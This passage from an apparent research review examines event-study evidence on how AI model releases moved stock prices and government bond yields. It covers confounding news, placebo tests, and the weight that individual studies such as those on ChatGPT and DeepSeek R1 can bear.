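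Changing the event window cannot exclude the Anthropic contract, because it became public on the day Gemini was released. The contract was also direct news about spending on AI computing, so a study that attributed that day's market movement to Gemini could be measuring investors' reaction to the contract.

### Chance and systematic overlap

OpenAI did not pick its date because a bank was about to fail. Accidents like this largely cancel out in an average over many releases, as the errors from an omitted factor do. Other news does not cancel out if it tends to accompany releases and push prices one way:

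average movement around releases = effect of the releases + average effect of the other news + chance error

Suppose other news typically moves a company's shares by 4% in either direction during the window. Averaged over 30 separate releases, the chance error is typically about 0.7%, and over 300 it is about 0.2%. Suppose also that labs put a third of their releases in weeks when technology companies report good results, which add 1.5% on average. The estimate is then 0.5 percentage points too high whether the study covers 30 releases or 300, so the larger study would make the researcher more confident in an estimate that is still biased.

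Labs have reasons to choose their release dates. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and Anthropic released Claude 4 on 22 May 2025, the last day of Microsoft's conference and the day after Google's ended. Fridays seem unpopular, as only two of the 30 dates that Andrews and Farboodi use fall on one, compared with six if they were spread evenly across weekdays. Their test does not reject an even spread, but with 30 dates it could detect only a strong preference. The weekday matters because the US government usually publishes its monthly employment report on a Friday, so model releases coincide with that report less often than randomly chosen days do.

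The release dates show little sign of being planned around company results. Three of the 30 releases came within one trading day of Nvidia's quarterly results: Claude 2.1 on 21 November 2023, GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro. If labs ignored Nvidia's calendar, one or two such coincidences would be normal, and three or more would happen about one time in six. Google and Microsoft have more reason to consider their own results when choosing release dates, since a new model gives executives something to show analysts.

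Comparing open with closed releases removes any bias common to both. Björkegren makes this point about bond yields, which moved in opposite directions for the two kinds of release. Timing could explain that difference only if labs timed the two kinds differently. They might, because most closed models come from American labs, which work around the American conference season, while DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December, when many Western traders are on holiday.

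### Why a narrow window is not enough

Shortening the window reduces other news but cannot remove it. Casini and McCloskey show this by dividing the New York trading day into 13 half-hours. If other news did not affect prices in any of them, it would never affect prices during trading hours, which is plainly false.

Casini and McCloskey prove that when the price change is regressed on a measure of the surprise in the announcement, the slope is a weighted average of causal effects under two main conditions, separability and relative exogeneity. Separability means that the surprise has the same effect on the price whatever other news there is. Relative exogeneity means that, in the limit, the variance of the surprise is infinitely larger than the variance of everything else in the window.

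A simple case shows what the second condition does. Let the measured surprise D be the sum of the true surprise e and some other news z, and let the price change be Y = βD + gz + u, where β is the effect of interest, g is the direct effect of the other news on the price, and u is unrelated noise. Then

slope = Cov(Y, D) / Var(D) = β + g × Var(z) / (Var(e) + Var(z))

The error is a tenth of g if the true surprise has nine times the variance of the other news, and half of g if the two variances are equal. The length of the window affects the error only through Var(z), which is usually higher for a longer window.

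Interest-rate decisions come close to meeting these conditions. Casini and McCloskey use days without announcements to estimate how much other news varies, and conclude that a one-day window is probably good enough for studying how the Federal Reserve's decisions affect real interest rates. Model releases are harder to study this way because D has to come from a rough substitute, such as a forecasting site, and because leaks shrink Var(e).

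The surprise must also be large at every event. A few enormous surprises can make the average variance look adequate even when other news contaminates most of the sample, and a sample that includes the R1 episode probably has this problem. Separability is also doubtful, because the effect of a release may depend on a share's valuation. Nvidia was trading at about 32 times earnings before the fall, according to *NVIDIA and other AI-related stocks suffering heavy losses today on DeepSeek R1*, and the same model might have caused a much smaller fall in a share with a lower multiple.

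The problem is worse when the surprise and the outcome are measured over windows of different lengths. Professional growth forecasts rise after surprise increases in interest rates, which has puzzled economists. Casini and McCloskey attribute this to comparing a 30-minute surprise with forecasts revised over a month, during which much other news arrives. Comparing a release-day surprise with a company's quarterly capex guidance would include about three times as much other news.

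### Checks, from the simplest to the most demanding

Before looking at prices, the researcher makes a news calendar that lists the central-bank meetings, economic statistics, company results, conferences, rival releases and trade announcements in every release window, with the hour of each. The calendar would rule out using GPT-4's release to study bonds and give a reason to end Gemini 3 Pro's window on 19 November. It would also show how few windows contain no other news. It cannot show how much each item moved prices, and it misses unreported events, such as a large fund selling its holdings.

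**Placebo dates from other calendars.** Random dates are the wrong comparison if labs favour certain kinds of day for releases. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also drew placebo dates from six calendars: Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, auctions of long-term government bonds, and the publication of figures for consumer prices, employment and retail sales. If labs released models at conferences, and yields always fell around conferences, the placebo dates would show the same fall as the releases. At long maturities, the fall in yields around releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer was still unusual compared with dates from all six calendars.

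The six calendars leave out company earnings reports, which are a likely source of systematic overlap for any study of AI shares. The conference calendar has only 18 dates for 30 releases, so every placebo draw uses the same dates, and only the choice of which dates count as good news for AI progress is random. Conferences are also full of AI announcements. If the conference dates had given results similar to the release dates, the researcher would not know whether the releases had no effect or the conferences had a similar one.

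Another version uses the same weekday one week earlier as the placebo day. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), a study of disagreement inside the Federal Reserve, does this for the days when the Fed publishes its minutes, and also marks the days with employment, inflation or GDP figures. This method removes weekday patterns, but AI releases are too close together for it. For 27 January 2025, the placebo day would be the holiday when R1 came out, and for Gemini 3 Pro it would be the day before GPT-5.1 came out.

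**Controls for economic surprises.** Researchers can add to the regression a measure of how far economic statistics differed from forecasts, so that an inflation shock is not counted as the effect of a model release. Andrews and Farboodi use an index of such surprises, the VIX and an index of news sentiment, each with 15 days of past values. Controlling for surprises works well for the inflation figures published on GPT-4's release day, but poorly for Stargate or a tariff threat, which no statistic records. Björkegren notes that AI releases may themselves move the VIX and the sentiment index, in which case controlling for them removes part of the effect. Surprises in official statistics are safer controls because a model released this week cannot change last month's inflation.

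If the banking crisis lowered the ten-year yield by 60 basis points during GPT-4's window, it would contribute 2 basis points to a simple average over 30 releases, where the whole estimated fall is a little over 10 at some maturities. Recalculating the average without GPT-4 shows whether the result depends on it. Andrews and Farboodi dropped every possible set of one, two and three dates, and Björkegren dropped pairs of one open and one closed release. Dropping releases can reveal that a result depends on one or two coincidences, but it can't detect a bias that all the releases share, since the remaining ones would have it too. It can also make a real effect look fragile if a few important models produced most of it.

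The pattern across shares is the best evidence of what caused the fall on 27 January. Reuters' *US futures steady after DeepSeek selloff, dollar higher* (2025) reported that Broadcom lost 17.4% and that the main index of chip shares lost 9.2%, its worst day since March 2020. Yet most American shares rose, and Apple gained 3.3%. Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption* recorded a 20% fall at Siemens Energy, a European maker of gas turbines and grid equipment. Fortune reported that Chinese shares linked to AI rose.

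Bad news about the economy or interest rates would have lowered most shares. A tariff on chips would hardly have hurt a German turbine maker, and it would not have helped Apple. The pattern fits the idea that AI would need less hardware and electricity than investors had thought.

The method is less effective at filtering out news that affects only AI companies, such as export controls or a large computing contract. The event being studied may also affect the comparison assets. CME Group described investors moving into government bonds, the yen and the Swiss franc, while health care, consumer staples, financial and property shares held up best. If some of the money leaving chip shares went into health care, the rise in health care shares was an effect of the DeepSeek news, and subtracting it exaggerates the fall in chip shares. Holidays can also distort foreign comparisons. Asian trading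 was thin that week for the Lunar New Year, and interactive investor's *Market snapshot* predicted that this would exaggerate price movements.

**Higher variance on event days.** The most demanding check accepts that other news is always present and uses ordinary days to learn what it looks like. Rigobon and Sack (2002), in *The Impact of Monetary Policy on Asset Prices*, wanted to know how share prices respond to interest rates, when all sorts of news moves both. On days when the Federal Reserve meets or its chairman testifies to Congress, news about policy adds extra variance. If everything else is as variable as usual, policy must account for the change in how rates and shares move together:

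response = (covariance on event days − covariance on ordinary days) / (variance on event days − variance on ordinary days)

Researchers could use the same idea to estimate how news from model releases affects a cloud company, with the daily return on a group of chip shares as the measure of news. These figures are invented, and all but the last row are in squared percentage points.

| | Ordinary days | Release days | Difference |
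|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of chip shares | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Covariance of chip shares and the cloud company | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Covariance divided by variance | 0.5 | 0.11 | −0.2 |

A researcher who looked only at release days would conclude that the cloud company's shares gain 0.11% when releases raise chip shares by 1%. Comparing release days with the other days gives a loss of 0.2%. General good news about technology raises both share prices, which hid the opposite effects that releases have on them. Rigobon and Sack found a similar gap in real data, though without a change of sign. Ordinary event studies understated the effect of interest rates on share prices and overstated their effect on government bond yields.

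The calculation assumes that only release news is more variable on release days, and that each of the two shares responds to a given kind of news in the same way on all days. The first assumption fails if labs tend to release models in conference weeks or near company results, because the calculation then attributes the extra variance from those events to release news. The method also needs a lot of data. With 30 release days, 170 ordinary days and a cloud company whose shares typically move by 1.5% on release days, the estimate of −0.2 would have a standard error of about 0.23 if returns were independent and normally distributed. Detecting an effect that small would take roughly five times as many days of both kinds.

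In *Multiple monetary policy shocks from daily data*, Burri and Kaufmann (2026) extend the method to several kinds of news at once. They need neither intraday prices nor exact announcement times, and their results for the Federal Reserve are similar to those of studies that use both. Their approach would suit model releases, which often have no agreed release time, and it might eventually separate news about a model's quality from news about its price. But each additional kind of news requires further assumptions about which prices it can move, and these are harder to base on theory for AI models than for interest rates.

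## What share prices did around model releases

Economists measured how share prices respond to new technology long before ChatGPT. *The Impact of New Product Introductions on the Market Value of Firms* (Chaney, Devinney and Winer, 1991) found that American companies' shares rose by about 0.75% more than expected over the three days around a product announcement. An effect of that size is too small to detect in a single launch. If a company's shares typically deviate from their expected return by 1.2% a day, a study would need about 30 separate launches to have an even chance of detecting it.

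Kogan, Papanikolaou, Seru and Stoffman (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, used share prices to estimate the dollar value of individual patents. The American patent office announces its grants every Tuesday, so they knew when investors learned of each one. They took the owner's share-price movement over three days, estimated how much of it came from the patent, and multiplied that by the company's market value. About 56% of applications succeed, so the price reaction to a grant reflects only the remaining 44% of the patent's value, and they divided by 0.44 to correct for this. This is the partial-anticipation formula with a historical success rate in place of betting odds.

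Patents are easier to study than models because there are more than a million of them and the government chooses the dates. The method also assumes that a patent never lowers its owner's value, whereas a model release can lower the value of almost any company in the study.

Both kinds of study measure private value, which is what shareholders gain. If a release adds $50 billion to the value of a lab's main backer, but $30 billion of that is profit that rivals would otherwise have earned, shareholders as a group gain only $20 billion. Customers may gain much more if the model saves them work, or nothing if the lab charges them the full value of that work. None of these sums measures planned spending on data centres.

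An open-weight model's value to its developer is a particularly poor guide to its total value, because the developer gives the model away and most of the benefit goes to others. DeepSeek also has no listed shares, so share-price studies of R1 can measure its effect only on other companies.

### ChatGPT

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of a single release, tests whether investors expected ChatGPT to benefit companies whose employees do work that AI could speed up. The researchers used an OpenAI model to assess whether AI could speed up each of 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations. By this measure, AI could speed up an average of 40% of tasks in white-collar occupations and 9% in blue-collar and service ones. They then used public career profiles to work out which occupations each listed company employed. The sample has 2,518 companies,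 according to a summary of the research by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *Generative AI and Firm Values*.

From the release on 30 November 2022 to 14 December, the most exposed fifth of companies gained 0.45% a day more than the least exposed fifth (t = 3.53), or about 5% more over the 11 trading days. The companies were sorted by their exposure on the day before the release. Adjusting for the market barely changed this gap. Adjusting for five common factors (the market, company size, valuation, profitability and investment) reduced it to 0.35% a day (t = 3.85).

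The researchers chose the two-week window based on the number of Twitter posts about ChatGPT, not on price movements, and windows of one and three weeks gave similar results. The gap did not appear in the periods just before and after, and it did not reverse over the next three months. Leaving out the technology sector hardly changed it.

However, other market news came out during the window. On the release day, the Nasdaq index rose more than 4% after the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, signalled smaller interest-rate rises. New inflation figures came out on 13 December, and the Fed raised rates the next day. Companies with many white-collar employees tend to be fast-growing, and fast-growing companies are more sensitive to interest rates. The five factors probably remove much of this difference, but not necessarily all of it. The t-statistics also come from the 11 days of the window,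 without the comparison with earlier days that Cohn and colleagues recommend.

In the first version of the paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) reported that shares in publishing, information and computing rose after the release, while those in finance and transport fell. Within finance, more exposed companies still did better than less exposed ones. By the end of March 2023, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths had passed 9%.

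Part of that further gain came in early March, before GPT-4's release. The researchers did not run an event study of GPT-4, because investors already knew the model existed and were unsure only about its abilities and release date.

Companies that sell AI products and equipment are more relevant to a study of AI investment. Eisfeldt and colleagues tried four ways to identify these companies, and three of the measures were associated with higher returns after ChatGPT's release. But one of the four was a list of AI beneficiaries that Goldman Sachs drew up in August 2023, after many of the shares on it had already risen. The main result, on labour savings, shows that investors expected AI to be useful to employers. That is one reason to build data centres, but the result does not show that investors expected more of them to be built.

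### DeepSeek R1

The share-price falls at Nvidia, other chipmakers and electricity suppliers on 27 January 2025 are the clearest movement that anyone has linked to a model release. Those companies sell the chips and electricity used to run AI. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary dissertation paper, instead studies companies that use AI.

Zhao counted a company as exposed if anyone mentioned generative AI on its quarterly calls with analysts in 2023 or 2024. Of 3,474 American companies, 733 were exposed. The sample leaves out AI developers and makers of computers and chips. From 21 to 28 January, the exposed companies' shares gained about 1.2% relative to the others, after adjusting for three common factors, company characteristics and industry.

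The gain was larger for small, young and financially constrained companies, as expected if a cheap model made AI affordable. It was also larger for companies with more research spending or more direct competitors. Zhao attributes this to privacy, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers does not have to send trade secrets to an outside lab. But the test cannot separate the effect of openness from that of price, since R1 cost about a thirtieth as much to use as OpenAI's comparable model.

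After the release, the exposed companies were more likely to discuss adopting DeepSeek's model or similar ones, and to use DeepSeek in code they published. This makes it less likely that their shares gained only because of excitement about AI.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The t-statistic for the gain is 6.80 in the simplest comparison and 2.63 after controlling for company characteristics and industry. Even 2.63 would normally be convincing, but the standard errors treat each company's return as a separate piece of evidence, and Cohn and colleagues showed that this produces many false positives. Zhao checked one earlier six-day window and found no significant effect, but a convincing test would need many such windows.

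Exposed companies also kept outperforming for a month afterwards. Zhao takes this as evidence that the gain was not an overreaction. It could also mean that investors took weeks to understand R1, or that these shares were rising faster than others for unrelated reasons.

Zhao multiplies 1.2% by the exposed companies' combined market value of $16.7 trillion and gets a gain of about $200 billion. This is probably too high, because the regression gives every company equal weight and the effect was larger among small companies, which account for little of the $16.7 trillion. Even a $200 billion gain would be only about a third of what Nvidia lost in a day.

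In a separate test, Zhao found that AI developers and hardware makers lost 4.6% on average over the same window, and those that had discussed generative AI lost more. The group is loosely defined, because it includes Tesla and Apple, which rose on 27 January.

Chinese shares linked to AI rose on the day American shares fell, and Zhao found a larger gain for exposed companies in China than in the United States. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so R1 may have been a bigger improvement on what companies there could already use. Zhao also asked 925 Chinese companies, through official investor websites, whether they used DeepSeek. About 23% said they already did and 32% said they planned to, but they had a reason to sound enthusiastic in front of investors.

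### How one release can hurt suppliers and help users

Chipmakers gain from a cheaper model only if the extra use it attracts outweighs the computing it saves on each task. Suppose the computing needed per word and the price per word both fall to a fraction f of what they were. If the elasticity of demand is e, meaning that a 1% price cut raises use by about e%, then

words processed change by a factor of f^(−e)

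computing used changes by a factor of f^(1−e)

If the price falls by 90%, f is 0.1, and the results are:

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Words processed | Computing used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 68% less |
| 1.0 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

Users gain in all three cases because the same work costs a tenth as much, but chipmakers gain only in the last. The fall in Nvidia's shares and the rise in AI users' shares are therefore consistent with each other if investors thought the elasticity was below one, at least over the next few years.

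Estimates of the elasticity do not settle this. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), the latest version of *AI Premium*, used data from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to more than 400 models. It found an elasticity of about 0.45 when comparing different models on the same day, and about 1.17 when following each model as its price changed. An earlier study of the same service found 0.55 and 1.08.

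These figures are probably too high for chipmakers. When one model becomes cheaper, some of its new use comes from people leaving other models, so total demand for AI rises less than demand for that model. But the estimates may also miss new uses that take years to develop.

Competing model developers can lose whatever the elasticity, because they have to cut prices or lose customers. Cloud companies are harder to classify. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, which R1 threatened, but it also rents out computing capacity and soon offered DeepSeek's model to its own customers. Companies that use the models may not keep their gains. If every insurer cuts its costs with the same free model, competition may force them all to pass the savings on to policyholders, in which case their shares will hardly move.

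### Kimi K3 and Anthropic's announcements in 2026

The first detailed comparison of R1 with a later release, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), suggests that different groups of companies can lose value each time. The later release was Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026. The largest losses after R1 were at companies that supply computing, while the largest after K3 were at competing labs without other strong businesses to support them. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which also own AI labs, had no significant losses.

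The paper's explanation is that K3 came with no claim comparable to DeepSeek's claim of a low training cost, so investors learned mainly that one more lab could supply a good model at that price. This fits the distinction between chip suppliers and rival labs. DeepSeek's claim had raised doubts about how many chips the industry needed, while another competitor threatens other labs' profits even if demand for chips is unchanged.

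The evidence on chip shares is weak, however. Nvidia fell 4.6% over the K3 window, compared with 17.0% for R1. At the illustrative volatility of 2.8% a day used for Nvidia earlier, this two-day fall is only slightly more than one standard error, before any adjustment for the market. The window also coincided with company results, a wider fall in the valuation of chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

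The two windows also start at different points relative to release, K3's the day before and R1's four days after, just before prices fell. This makes R1's effect look larger relative to K3's, but no plausible choice of window would remove a difference of this size.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studied share prices around three Anthropic announcements from early 2026, over the three days centred on each one. The clearest reaction came around 24 February, when shares fell most at companies that sell work AI might speed up, such as modernising old computer systems. Shares in financial companies that would use the technology did not fall in the same way. In the ChatGPT study, by contrast, exposure to AI raised a company's value. The results probably differ because the companies whose shares fell most in February sell the exposed work, while those in the ChatGPT study mostly pay employees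 to do it.

The paper calls its results exploratory, and two details support that caution. Around 24 February, trading volume was about 2.1 times normal for the service vendors, but it was also about twice normal for the comparison companies. Either the announcement affected the comparison group too, or something else was moving the whole market. Another of the three events, a report on the labour market, fell on 5 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.4. None of the three was a model release, so the study is better evidence of how investors sort companies into winners and losers than of the effect of a new model.

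### Averages over many releases

If a release hurts some companies and helps others, a broad share index may barely move. Andrews and Farboodi found that around the 30 closed-model releases they studied, the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly followed the average path around randomly chosen dates. The short periods of significant movement came early in the window, well before the release. The results differed little between releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner and those after which they expected it later.

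The study is weak evidence that releases have no effect on share prices. It followed prices for 30 trading days on each side of a release. Using the same illustrative volatility for Nvidia, the average movement would have to exceed about 10% to be significant for the 17 releases that brought forecasts closer, and about 12% for the other 13, even if none of the windows overlapped. Smaller effects would probably go undetected. Andrews and Farboodi treated shares as a secondary test because a share price depends on both expected profits and the rate at which investors discount them, while a government bond's price depends mainly on the discount rate.

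Borri and colleagues avoid the problem of offsetting effects by comparing companies with each other. They estimate how closely each company's shares moved with growth in the use of AI models on OpenRouter over the previous 13 weeks. Before each release, they select the fifth of companies with the strongest positive link and the fifth with the weakest or most negative link. The table shows how much more the first group gained from the release day to the fifth trading day after it, with t-statistics in brackets.

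| Adjustment | 29 releases by leading labs | 36 releases by other developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73% (3.31) | 0.98% (2.60) |
| Market | 1.23% (2.12) | 0.71% (1.75) |
| Five factors | 0.75% (1.39) | 0.24% (0.71) |
| Five factors and momentum | 0.93% (1.80) | 0.25% (0.72) |

Momentum is the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. Adjusting for momentum and the five factors roughly halves the effect for the leading labs, and none of the results that adjust for three or more factors is significant at the 5% level in any of the paper's three windows.

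The unadjusted figure also includes the portfolio's ordinary gain, which was 0.34% a week in weeks without a release by a leading lab. That comes to about 0.4% over six trading days, so perhaps 1.3 of the 1.73 percentage points are specific to releases.

The paper describes the responses to other developers' releases as more muted, and the estimates are indeed smaller. But the difference between the two groups is about 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of a little over 0.6 if the two sets of releases are independent, so the data cannot establish that a release by OpenAI or Google moves shares more than one by a smaller developer.

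Some of the windows also overlap, which makes the t-statistics too high. For example, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash came out a day apart. R1 has an unusually large effect on the average. Its window includes 27 January, and if the gap between the two groups moved by 15 percentage points that week, R1 alone would change the average by half a point.

It is also unclear what this measure of exposure captures. Each estimate rests on only 13 weekly returns, and OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use, mostly by developers. The companies with the strongest positive links include Western Digital and Lumentum, which supply data centres, but also the travel company Expedia. The chipmaker AMD has one of the most negative links. By industry, retail has the highest average exposure, and technology companies average close to zero. A gain for the most exposed group therefore does not mean that investors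 expected more spending on chips.

Borri and colleagues found that exposure to the use of closed models predicted higher returns (0.52% a week, t = 2.52), while exposure to the use of open models predicted a smaller, statistically insignificant gain (0.23% a week, t = 1.30). These results are based on how much people use the models, so they don't measure reactions to releases, and the study did not compare open with closed releases.

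The only direct comparison of open and closed releases comes from Björkegren, and it is inconclusive. In 2023 and 2024, the S&P 500, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. These six results are closer to one or two independent results, because the five companies make up a large part of the index and tend to move together. With the 2025 releases included, the S&P 500 did about equally well around both kinds of release, and Google and Amazon did slightly better around open ones. Most of the differences were not statistically significant in either period.

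### How much weight the studies can bear

The ratings below cover only what each study shows about share prices. They depend on whether the researchers fixed their analysis choices before seeing the returns, accounted for other news and tested enough ordinary days.

| Study | Main strength | Main weakness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Exposure measured from jobs, and a window chosen from public attention | One release, in a fortnight with major news on interest rates | Moderate |
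| Borri and colleagues | 65 releases, with exposure estimated before each one | Results weaken after factor adjustment, and exposure is hard to interpret | Moderate |
| Andrews and Farboodi | Tested against thousands of sets of random dates | Too imprecise to detect moderate effects on Nvidia | Low for shares |
| Zhao | Separates users from suppliers and checks later adoption | Standard errors ignore how companies' shares move together | Low to moderate |
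| Björkegren | Compares open and closed releases directly | Direction changes for some companies when 2025 is included | Low for shares |
| *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* | Compares losses across different kinds of company | Two releases, inconsistent windows and a war in one of them | Low |
| *AI Agents in Financial Markets* | Groups companies by how AI affects their revenue | Few companies' reactions are separable from market-wide trading, and no event is a model release | Low |

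Zhao's result would be the easiest to strengthen, because the exposure scores already exist and comparing the results with earlier days would need only past share prices.

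## What bond yields did around open and closed releases

Because a government bond's payments are fixed, its price moves mainly with interest rates, and its yield rises when its price falls. Long-term yields reflect how fast people expect the economy to grow, how much they want to save and how much companies want to borrow. They are also part of the cost of a data centre. A company that borrows for 20 years pays roughly the government's yield plus a margin for default risk, and a company that spends its own cash gives up what that cash could earn elsewhere.

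Standard theory predicts that good news about AI will raise yields. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set out the argument. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years see less need to save now, and so do people who expect AI to have killed everyone by then. With less saving, borrowers have to pay more. In its simplest form,

long-term real interest rate ≈ ρ + γg + d

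where "real" means after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected annual growth of consumption, γ is how strongly people prefer steady consumption to uneven consumption, and d is the annual probability of an event after which savings no longer matter. That event could be extinction or an abundance so great that nobody needs savings. If γ is 2, expecting growth of 3% a year instead of 2% raises the rate by two percentage points. Uncertainty about growth has the opposite effect, because people save more as a precaution.

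Chow and colleagues found that real yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to be higher before periods of faster growth. Rachel (2025), who modelled why interest rates fell for so long, lists AI among the forces that could push them up again.

### Closed releases

Yields have fallen around closed releases. Across the 30 release dates that Andrews and Farboodi studied, US government bond yields fell by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-protected government bonds and highly rated corporate bonds also fell.

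The statistical significance of these falls depends on the window, the test and the group of releases. The table gives p-values corrected for testing twelve bond series at once. The permutation test compares the release dates with random dates, and the time-shift test moves the yields relative to the release dates.

| Releases | Trading days on each side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
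| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts of general AI closer | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 that brought forecasts of general AI closer | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts further away | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts further away | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The falls in yields came with the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. But a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ. Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by the size of the forecast revision and by the change in yields, which tests the link more directly. In the six-week window the two rankings had a correlation of 0.50 for ten-year bonds and 0.59 for 20-year bonds, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. In the twelve-week window the link was not statistically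 significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.441.

Other AI news in the same weeks could have moved both, which would still connect yields with AI but not necessarily with the release.

The fall in long-maturity bond yields around the 17 releases was still unusual after controls for economic surprises. It was also unusual compared with placebo dates from other calendars. Leaving out any one release changed the result little, but leaving out some sets of two or three made it insignificant.

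Comparing results across periods may be the most useful check, because a 2025 draft by Andrews and Farboodi covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, which makes the 2025 releases partly a new test. The estimates for releases that brought forecasts closer had the same sign in 2022–23, 2024 and 2025, though each period had only three to nine such releases. For the other group, yields fell in some periods and rose in others.

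### Open releases

Björkegren found the same fall around closed releases but a rise around open ones. Between the tenth and fifteenth trading day after a release, the yield on 30-year government bonds was 13 to 18 basis points below its pre-release level for closed models and 11 to 15 above it for open ones, a difference of 27 to 30 basis points. The next table shows the change from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, in basis points and relative to the general trend, with p-values in brackets.

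| Bond | Open releases | Closed releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-year government | −4.5 (0.50) | −9.8 (0.07) | 5.3 (0.53) |
| 10-year government | +12.8 (0.07) | −19.5 (<0.01) | 32.3 (<0.01) |
| 30-year government | +12.8 (0.06) | −17.6 (0.01) | 30.4 (<0.01) |
| 30-year inflation-protected | +6.8 (0.17) | −9.6 (0.05) | 16.4 (0.02) |
| Corporate, over 15 years | +16.2 (0.04) | −14.6 (0.06) | 30.8 (0.01) |

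The difference between open and closed releases is about half as large for inflation-protected bonds as for ordinary ones. The rest seems to come from expected inflation, which rose around open releases and fell around closed ones. Companies deciding whether to build care mostly about real interest rates, so the relevant difference is closer to 16 basis points than 30.

The rise in yields around open releases is a weaker finding than the fall around closed ones. The rise becomes hard to distinguish from the general trend if Björkegren uses only the 2023 and 2024 releases, shortens the window to five days on each side, or controls for other news. The fall around closed releases and the difference between the two kinds hold up under most of these changes. When Björkegren shuffled the labels "open" and "closed" among the release dates, few of the shuffles produced a difference as large as the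 real one.

Much of the movement in yields came before anyone could use the models. By the day before a closed release, the 30-year yield had already fallen by 12.2 of the total 17.6 basis points. For open releases, it had risen by 4.7 of the total 12.8. The releases can explain the whole movement only if bond traders learned a great deal in advance, and more about closed models than open ones. On the release day and the day after, yields fell by 3.1 basis points for closed releases and rose by 3.4 for open ones. If yields typically move by 6 basis points a day, that difference of 6.5 is about 2.6 standard errors (ignoring overlaps between releases). Yields may well respond to the release itself, but this two-day difference is about a fifth of the headline difference.

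The size of the estimates is another reason to doubt them. If 24 closed releases each permanently lowered the 30-year yield by 17.6 basis points, together they lowered it by 4.2 percentage points, about as much as the whole yield on long-term government bonds in this period. Other forces, possibly including open releases, would have had to raise yields by a similar amount. Björkegren's estimate for all 47 releases together was close to zero and not statistically significant, so AI releases as a whole may have changed yields very little.

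### Adding Meta and DeepSeek

A different mix of releases could explain most of the apparent contradiction between Björkegren's results and those of Andrews and Farboodi, who found similar results after adding 14 releases by the open-weight developers Meta and DeepSeek. If Björkegren's estimates for 30-year bonds are exactly right, yields would fall by a simple average of about 8 basis points over 30 closed and 14 open releases, but by less than 3 over Björkegren's own 24 closed and 23 open releases. Adding the open releases would therefore weaken the fall in Andrews and Farboodi's sample without eliminating it, and they did find less statistical significance after adding them.

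Their check also grouped releases by the change in forecasts rather than by licence, so open and closed models were in the same groups. It tests whether the link between yields and AI forecasts depends on the choice of labs, but it cannot show whether yields respond differently to open models.

The two studies also use different open releases. Eleven of the 14 that Andrews and Farboodi added are on Björkegren's list, and the other twelve on that list come from Alibaba, Mistral, Google and OpenAI. If yields had risen only around those twelve, the Meta and DeepSeek releases could resemble closed ones. Björkegren's charts of individual releases are evidence against this, because yield paths are higher across the whole spread of open releases, not just for a few. Running Andrews and Farboodi's regression on all 44 dates, with separate effects for open and closed models, would settle the question.

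### Three-day windows and the natural rate

Christensen and Rudebusch doubt that long windows can isolate AI news, since much else happens in 31 or 61 trading days. They used three days around each of 26 closed releases and added up the changes. Their outcome was the natural rate of interest, which they measured with four models of government bond prices. Each model estimates the average real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, after removing the extra return that investors demand for holding long-term bonds. (Some of the models also remove an allowance for bonds that are hard to sell.)

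Over the 75 trading days in these windows, the four estimates of the natural rate fell by 23, 26, 27 and 35 basis points. Over the whole period since their low points in 2020 and 2021, they rose by 96 to 147 basis points, so news about AI does not seem to explain the rise. The falls were spread fairly evenly over the releases, but the statistical evidence is modest because three of the four are significant at the 10% level and only one of those at 5%.

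The estimates also fell by 23 basis points on average around Federal Reserve meetings. Yields may have tended to fall around many kinds of prominent events in these years and rise on ordinary days, which would make the fall around AI releases less distinctive than it looks.

The market real interest rate for the same period, five to ten years ahead, fell by about 63 basis points in the AI windows. Less than half of that was a fall in the natural rate. The rest was a fall in the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds, so explaining the whole drop by expected growth would probably overstate how much beliefs about growth changed.

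### Why yields might have moved

**Lower expected growth.** Andrews and Farboodi start from a model close to the formula above. Uncertainty about long-run growth accumulates, so if releases had increased it, interest rates would have fallen more for the distant future than for the nearer future. Beyond ten years, the rates implied by inflation-protected bonds fell by about 0.098 percentage points at each horizon, which suggests that uncertainty played little part. With γ at 2, this means that each release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 points, or 1.47 points over thirty releases. An investor who expected 2% growth when ChatGPT came out would now expect about 0.5%, which is hard to believe because AI kept improving during that period.

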